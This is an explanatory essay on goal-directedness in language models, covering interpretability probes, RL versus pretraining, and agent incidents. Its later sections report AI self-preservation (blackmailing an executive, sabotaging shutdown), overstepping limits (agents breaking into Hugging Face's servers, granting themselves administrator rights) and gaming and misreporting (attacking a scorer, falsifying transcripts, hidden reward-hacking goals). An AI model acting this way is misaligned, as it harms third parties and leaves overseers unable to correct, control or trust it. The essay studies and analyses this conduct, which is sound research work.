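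The model mostly behaved as an agent trying to reach the goal would. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was interfering with the goal in the prompt.

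They then trained probes to predict what was in each square, using activations from just before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right for only 39% of squares, while a small neural-network probe was right for about 76%. The decoded maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls.

A mistaken step might be sensible if the model has a mistaken map. The researchers therefore worked out the best steps on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual steps:

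| Grid | Steps that were best on the real grid | Steps that were best on the decoded map | Mistaken steps that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to inaccurate maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some mistakes would match the decoded map by chance, since one or two of the four possible steps are usually best on any map. The real grid also predicted the model's steps at least as well as the decoded map did at every size, so the model may represent more of the grid than the probe recovered. Allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal made the decoded maps fit better, but it made the test easier to pass.

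Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak comparison, because paths often continue in a straight line. If a path keeps its direction 70% of the time, a probe that predicted only the first step, with the same 41.5% accuracy, could get five in a row right about 10% of the time by repeating it. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the next step, but weaker evidence that they contain a long plan.

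Editing gave the least encouraging result. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The map there may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may keep copies elsewhere. Even if the model did use the map, it would show only where the goal square was. The prompt supplied the goal of reaching that square, and the probes did not identify a separate part that made the model pursue it.

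### Traits as directions

To look for a character trait in a model, researchers can average its activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. The difference is a list of numbers *v*, which they call a direction. They can measure how strongly the activations *h* point along *v*, or try to strengthen the trait by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the edit.

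*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions two findings that fit the persona account. Lu and co-authors found that a model represents the Assistant with much the same machinery it uses for other human and fictional characters. Sofroniew and co-authors found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant.

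Directions provide some of the separation that the mathematical picture predicts, because researchers can try to change a disposition without retraining the model's knowledge. But a direction for anger or kindness does not rank outcomes as a utility function does, since an angry character can want almost anything.

### A network as a coalition

If a network contains many characters and tendencies, something has to combine them into one answer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory of how this combination works. It proves theorems about an idealised model and does not identify sub-agents in a real network.

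Each sub-agent *i* assigns a probability P*ᵢ*(*o*) to each outcome *o*, and its utility is the logarithm of that probability, because pretraining also maximises log-probability. The whole network's probabilities are

P(*o*) = (1/Z) × P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × …,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, polite and rude, and two sub-agents with equal weight. If one gives politeness a probability of 90% and the other 50%, the network is polite 75% of the time. The first sub-agent is worse off than it would be alone, and the second has no preference. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, combining two different sub-agents in this way can never benefit one without harming the other. With three or more outcomes, all the members of a coalition can gain.

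They also formalise the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a good character makes its opposite easier to bring out. If developers increase the weight of a benevolent sub-agent but the network's overall behaviour hardly changes, either similar sub-agents must have lost weight or an opposed one must have gained it.

The theory has the same weakness as the claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities can come from any number of different sub-agents. For example, two sub-agents that give politeness a probability of about 96% and 25% respectively also produce a combined probability of 75%. The network's outputs therefore can't show which sub-agents it contains, or whether it contains any. Lee and colleagues say that the components of their model need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained network.

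### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues offer more direct evidence of shared internal parts. They named their finding after the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a few items of information available to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

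J = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*,

which measures how a small change in that layer's activations *h* affects the final layer's activations at the same point in the text or later. They average over a thousand prompts, so that J reflects a general readiness to say a word and not an accident of one context. Combining J with the model's own rule for turning final activations into words gives one direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. About 25 of these directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

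Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. In another test, the model was about to end a line of verse with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" before the model reached the rhyme, it wrote "morning light" instead. The model had chosen the rhyme in advance, and that choice affected the word before it.

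Different processes can use the same representation. Swapping the representation of France for that of China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and a swap of twice the strength worked in 101. This fits the mathematical picture, which predicts, among other things, that knowledge is held in a common format that many procedures can use. But even the stronger swap failed in about half the trials, so the model may also use other formats.

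Much of the model's work bypasses the workspace. When the model was given a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace made it say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active directions at each point, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test. It hardly affected simpler tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. These results suggest that flexible reasoning is separate from automatic habits, though both use the same layers.

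Gurnee and colleagues' paper comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but it has outside support. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes a contribution from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. He doubts some of the finer details and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

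### Looking for goals in the workspace

The workspace contains signs of preferences, but they don't always control behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between states of the world, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer for it, picking the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model defended the option it had been given in 88% of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or a choice that plainly contradicted someone else's aims, it defended that only 3% of the time. An agent with a goal might also give way in a conversation where nothing is at stake, so a test with real consequences would be more informative.

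Training can also put values into the workspace. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them, then tested it on tasks where nobody asked. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 but did not affect the original model. The improvement therefore depended on concepts that researchers could identify and remove. In a second test, about roles with hidden deceptive instructions, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

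The best candidate for a general goal comes from a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens when the model was about to give a recipe, describe itself or multiply 17 by 23, but never in a model without this training. This looks like one goal that is present in every context, as the mathematical picture predicts, though the researchers had put it there on purpose.

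A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks gave a different result. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it started ordinary programming requests, even if there was no test to cheat on. They did not appear when the request was unrelated to programming. This is closer to the context-bound tendency that the learned picture predicts. The words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning.

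In both cases the evidence is lens readings, which cannot show that these words drive the models' behaviour. A stronger test would replace the supposed goal and check whether the model pursues the new one in recipes, arithmetic and everything else while its knowledge stays the same.

Even a successful edit can be hard to interpret. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but did not do so in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. On the mathematical picture, the model may have kept the same goals but lost its belief that the situation was a test. On the learned picture, the edit may have changed the context the model was responding to, which brought out a different tendency.

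The lens could also miss a goal entirely, because it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. It lists these concepts without showing how they relate, so "reward" could be a goal of the model or just a topic it is processing. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass the workspace, as writing Spanish does.

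## Where capability comes from: human data or reinforcement learning

Editing a network can show which parts of it a skill depends on, but not which stage of training produced the skill. Much of the disagreement about danger depends on which stage it was. Byrnes's fairly mild view of today's language models depends on his claim that nearly all their ability comes from pretraining. If reinforcement learning (RL) supplies much of it, today's models are already partly the kind of system he fears. In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he concedes that his claim isn't obvious and cites three studies from 2025 to support it. One reader replied that RL makes up a growing share of training, so studies of earlier models may not stay relevant for long.

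### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known comparison of the two sources. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights, was given only the rules, and learned entirely from self-play. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, though it also had a better network design. Human games had given AlphaGo a head start, but they weren't necessary to reach that level of play. AlphaZero then mastered chess and shogi as well through self-play alone.

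Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why language is different from Go. A Go player chooses among at most 361 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) at every step, and an answer may be thousands of tokens long. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so RL would have nothing to strengthen. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which finds some right answers by following patterns it learned in pretraining. But these patterns also restrict what it tries, since most attempts that depart from them are nonsense and score zero.

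Another advantage of self-play in Go is that one copy of the program wins however badly both play, so every game contains something to reinforce. In contrast, a model learns nothing from a mathematics problem it never solves, because it has no successful attempt to reinforce.

### Whether a right answer is within reach

RL raises scores on mathematics and programming tests. To find out whether it also adds new abilities, Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models, the same models before RL. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

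Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, has risen from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving the second. Its pass@256 is therefore nearly 100%, while the RL model's is 50%.

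In practice, researchers make a larger number of attempts *n*, count the right ones *c*, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from these include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yue and colleagues found the pattern in this example in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition, a base model eventually solved 23. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers.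 Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more likely to give answers they could already reach, and put some others out of reach. Distillation from a stronger model instead raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained a valid derivation. The results on coding problems showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is much harder to produce by luck.

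It is less well established that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve than that it fails to widen it. After shorter training with six different algorithms, pass@256 (the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) stayed within about two points of the base model's. Pass@k is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a right answer among 256 doesn't help someone who can't recognise it.

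### Getting the answers out without training

If RL only makes a model favour the answers it was already most likely to give, a different way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. There are too many possible answers to list, so their program writes a draft and then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. It keeps either the new version or the old one by a rule that favours the one with the higher probability under the model, without checking whether either answer is right.

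The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on one attempt.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, less random choice of each token | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Making the choice of each token less random recovered two-thirds of the gain from RL in mathematics. Much of what looks like new ability in such comparisons may therefore come from reduced randomness. Karan and Du's method recovered more of the gain but required generating about nine times as much text.

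Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the networks for the difference between base models and models trained to reason. They sorted the sentences in the trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each type, they found a direction that brings out the behaviour when added to the base model's activations. As the base model wrote, they used signals from the trained model to decide which direction to add and when. These hybrids recovered about 76% of the trained model's improvement over the base model when it had been trained with RL, but only about 11% when it had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). The researchers infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new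 ones.

A year later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Karan and Du's sampling method did not help on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they tested it with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10% on one attempt and the RL-trained model 19.3%, but the sampling method solved only 9.8%. On the easier MATH-500 problems it gained a few points, far fewer than RL did. Making a model more likely to give its most probable answer evidently helps most when that answer is already right.

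Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side, using the trained model's token wherever the two differed on the best next token and the base model's everywhere else. The trained model's tokens made up only about 4% of the text, but the mixture solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. Where the models differed, the base model's own top-ranked token worked much less well than the trained model's, so the benefit came mainly from the specific tokens the trained model supplied.

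This result fits Venhoff and colleagues' account, but the borrowed tokens had more influence than their 4% share suggests. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, and each borrowed token changed everything the base model wrote after it. Pretraining supplied the mathematical knowledge and nearly all the words, while RL supplied decisions that the base model rarely made well on its own.

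### Abilities the base model lacked

The clearest case of RL producing a new ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for its solutions so that no model could have seen such a solution in training. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL failed on these puzzles because every attempt scored zero.

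The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This improved the programs but hardly ever produced a complete solution. After this warm-up, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model could also solve new puzzles from the same family.

Even here, an ability that looks new may only have been very rare in the base model. Failing 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles is compatible with a success rate as high as about 1 in 4,000. Sun and colleagues' training made 768 attempts per step, or more than 300,000 over the long plateau, so it could have found and strengthened something too rare to appear in the test. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so any answer can appear if *k* is large enough. In practice, it matters whether training can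 find good answers that would take too much computation to find by sampling, and in this case it did.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer than usual, using a method they call *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They too report strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stalled or even declined.

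Several studies suggest that RL can sometimes teach models to combine skills they already have, but is less effective at teaching them new strategies. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that models can acquire new skills during RL by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL helped only if the model had already seen skills combined. It chained algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next. A model that had seen two-part examples learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts, but a model that had mastered the individual problems without ever seeing a chain didn't improve at all. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL greatly improved single mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their trained models did worst on tasks that called for an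 unconventional solution.

Later work has used stronger models to extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems a model can barely solve or just fails to solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several families of models. Since the teacher introduced the new ways of reasoning, the result supports Yue and colleagues' view that new ability tends to come from outside the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cautious consensus that RL sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

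An edge that moves with training is a weak limit, because a model that has learned to chain three steps can start learning to chain five. Recombination can also achieve a lot. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* credits RL with helping models handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, and a good deal of original mathematics would fit that description. These experiments can't show how far a model can go by repeating the process, which is the important question for Byrnes's argument. Most of them used models with at most 32 billion weights and probably much less RL than the leading developers use.

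### Results beyond the human record

Unsolved problems test more directly whether models can go beyond what people know, because no human text contains the answers. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, has a FrontierMath collection of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that is not yet public, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The check rules out faulty reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).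 The number of manuscripts is also hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted. The number attempted is known for the Erdős run, which is smaller.

If even a modest share of these proofs hold up, language models can do more than repeat what people have written. Byrnes accepts that models can go slightly beyond existing work and doubts only that they can keep going without people, so the proofs don't refute him. Mathematics also suits RL unusually well, since a program can check a formal proof with very little computation.

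ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of novelty, using interactive environments that people can solve but that are unfamiliar to the models. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

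The 37-point gap arose without any change in the model's weights, so neither score measures the effect of training alone. The scores also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL. Separating them would require running the same tests on the base model, which is why most research on the question uses models with public weights.

### Uneven ability

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns against inferring general ability from impressive results like these. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, but language models can solve advanced mathematics problems and then fail at school arithmetic. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that adding irrelevant details to arithmetic problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and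 twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, since the small kiwis still count.

Mitchell also explains how test scores can mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. One network that classified skin lesions had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Mitchell attributes language models' uneven abilities to how they learn, which is by passively predicting text, without a body or curiosity about the world.

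Her examples come from older models, and newer ones may handle the kiwis correctly. Her broader point fits the learned picture, in which ability follows training, better than the idea of one general reasoning process that improves everywhere at once. But we can't tell from unevenness whether ability comes from text or from optimisation. AlphaZero learned nothing from people, and its abilities are more uneven than any chatbot's: it is superhuman at three board games and can do nothing else. RL on checkable tasks should also make language models more uneven, because it improves them most on tasks where a program can check the answers.

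### Learning after training ends

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, want to extend AlphaZero's method to the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can't take AI much further in fields such as mathematics and science. They propose that agents instead learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or a student's exam results. Yue and colleagues also suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found. Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's plan has an unsolved alignment problem.

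Byrnes uses a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box for thousands of years to ask whether they could do this themselves. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release. A released model can learn from text in its context window, but it loses what it learned when that text is removed. Continual learning means learning that lasts and accumulates.

The reader who debated the box with Byrnes compared the model to competent adults who can read and write but forget everything after an hour. The reader suggested that such people might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes and finding better ways to organise them. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 lend this some support, since better management of the model's context raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the environments in that test are tiny compared with the new sciences that Byrnes doubts a model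 could learn from notes alone.

Updating the weights would avoid that difficulty, and developers already do it during RL. They may have stopped short of continual learning partly for commercial reasons. A company that releases a new model every few months has less need for the old one to keep learning, and if every customer's copy learned different things, that learning would be hard to carry over to the next release. Learning speed is a harder problem. A person may pick up an office task after five demonstrations, but a model might need 500, which few employers would give. In a simulation or a proof checker, 500 attempts are easy to run, so continual learning may arrive first in the fields where RL already works best.

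In a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything a person can. He admitted that what language models can now do would probably have surprised him. He still expected them to struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done, written about or produced as training data for AI companies.

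OpenAI's manuscripts are the most serious challenge to that expectation so far, but they came from a model whose developers could draw on all of human mathematics. A small version of the sealed box would be a better test. Researchers could invent a branch of mathematics, give copies of a model the axioms and a proof checker, and leave them to work for several months. If the copies kept proving harder theorems by building on their own earlier ones, Byrnes would be wrong about what language models can do. Researchers could also examine whether the copies had become more ruthless.

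## Agents that acted outside their instructions: staged tests and incidents of 2026

One way to judge whether AIs trained for results become ruthless is to look at what they do when they can't finish a task within the rules. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from scenarios that researchers had written. That year, agents also broke rules in ways nobody had planned, and investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning.

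### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models handle the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

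In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested models by giving them a series of mathematics problems and warning that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7.

Critics say that such scenes invite the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the emails place a threat next to the means of averting it and leave the model few other options. In the shutdown test, the prompt told the model both to finish the problems and to accept being switched off. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. This suggests that the models more likely misjudged what the user wanted than valued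 survival.

The blackmail is harder to explain as playing along with a story, because Opus 4 attempted it in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The editing experiment on Sonnet 4.5 supports the same conclusion, since the model attempted blackmail only after researchers removed concepts such as "fake".

Sornette, Lera and Wu, in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), explain such behaviour without attributing hidden malice to the model. They argue that language models learn from the whole record of human dealings, including threats and coercion as well as contracts and laws. They regard blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary bargaining that arises when one side has far more power or information than the other. On this account, a model that holds a secret and faces replacement does what people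 in stories and history have often done. The explanation fits the staged tests well, because they contain all the elements of a familiar plot.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without a scripted scenario to follow. OpenAI was testing the agents' computer-security skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

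Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

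Many of the tasks were impossible because the assigned weakness could not give access to the flag. An agent stuck on one of these found it could leave notes for other agents in a shared software store, and it asked for help. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the assigned weakness.

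Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. Some targeted Hugging Face in case it held records showing how the scorer worked. They found login credentials left exposed online, and on 11 July they broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents were trying to evade a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. They pursued their goal with a false belief about the obstacle, much as the language model in the maze may have followed an inaccurate map.

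### What the agents wanted

In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for material that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who had helped reconstruct the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion about their main motive. It had AI systems label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

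| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer had graded it.

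Levine writes that another AI agent, not a human, supplied the goal of hacking the site. The idea did spread that way, but only a quarter of the sampled agents were carrying out an assignment. Most had their own use for the attack once another agent had suggested it.

Some agents weighed risks much as decision theory recommends. One planned to leave behind a program that would tamper with the scoring after the agent submitted its work. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, so it dropped the plan. Others accepted far worse odds to benefit the group, volunteering for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. Some ended their runs this way. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

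Such sacrifices often lost the agent little, because an agent that had already seen the calculated flag expected the scorer to disqualify it anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR did not notice any agent that took others' help while working only for itself. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent that cared only about its own score would protect its own run. The behaviour makes more sense if each agent cared about the whole group's success, or had simply learned to help collaborators.

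Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so this is also a real case of the cooperation between copies that decision theorists debate. But OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents. That is a simpler explanation for the cooperation, so the case doesn't show that the model had adopted evidential decision theory.

### Rules they broke and rules they kept

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. METR found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack.

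A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Two others were working through a computer that the group had broken into. One of them had access to someone's email account and asked the group whether it should write to a researcher to request a private dataset. The other vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first obeyed.

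No agent tried to alert a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and succeeded in about 7% of them. All the fakes METR found were small trials. The agents almost always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

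These scruples don't fit a planner that uses whatever works, since the agents might well have obtained the dataset by sending an email. They look more like separate habits, some of which survived when the more important ones failed. The deception is closer to Byrnes's prediction that an aversion to lying turns into an aversion to getting caught, because the agents hid their cheating from the one observer they expected to penalise it.

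### What training had rewarded

OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The company's technical report on the incident suggests where those strategies came from.

According to OpenAI, the research model had earned rewards for similar conduct in training. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another needed to set the time on a social media post, which its tools did not allow, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

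The message board had precedents too. In May, an agent in training could not open a file it needed, so it left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. Unauthorised communication remained about as frequent throughout the run that OpenAI examined, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

Agents misbehaved mainly when their tasks were hard. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. This pattern suggests that the agents were persisting when they met an obstacle, rather than acting on a general wish to attack computers.

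The scoring gave the agents no reason to stop cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent caught cheating got the same failing mark as one that admitted defeat, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an article in Fortune. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, a cheat that works with probability *p* scores *p* on average. Admitting that a task is impossible scores 0, so cheating has the higher average score even when it is very unlikely to work. If getting caught scored −1 instead, the average score for cheating would be *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

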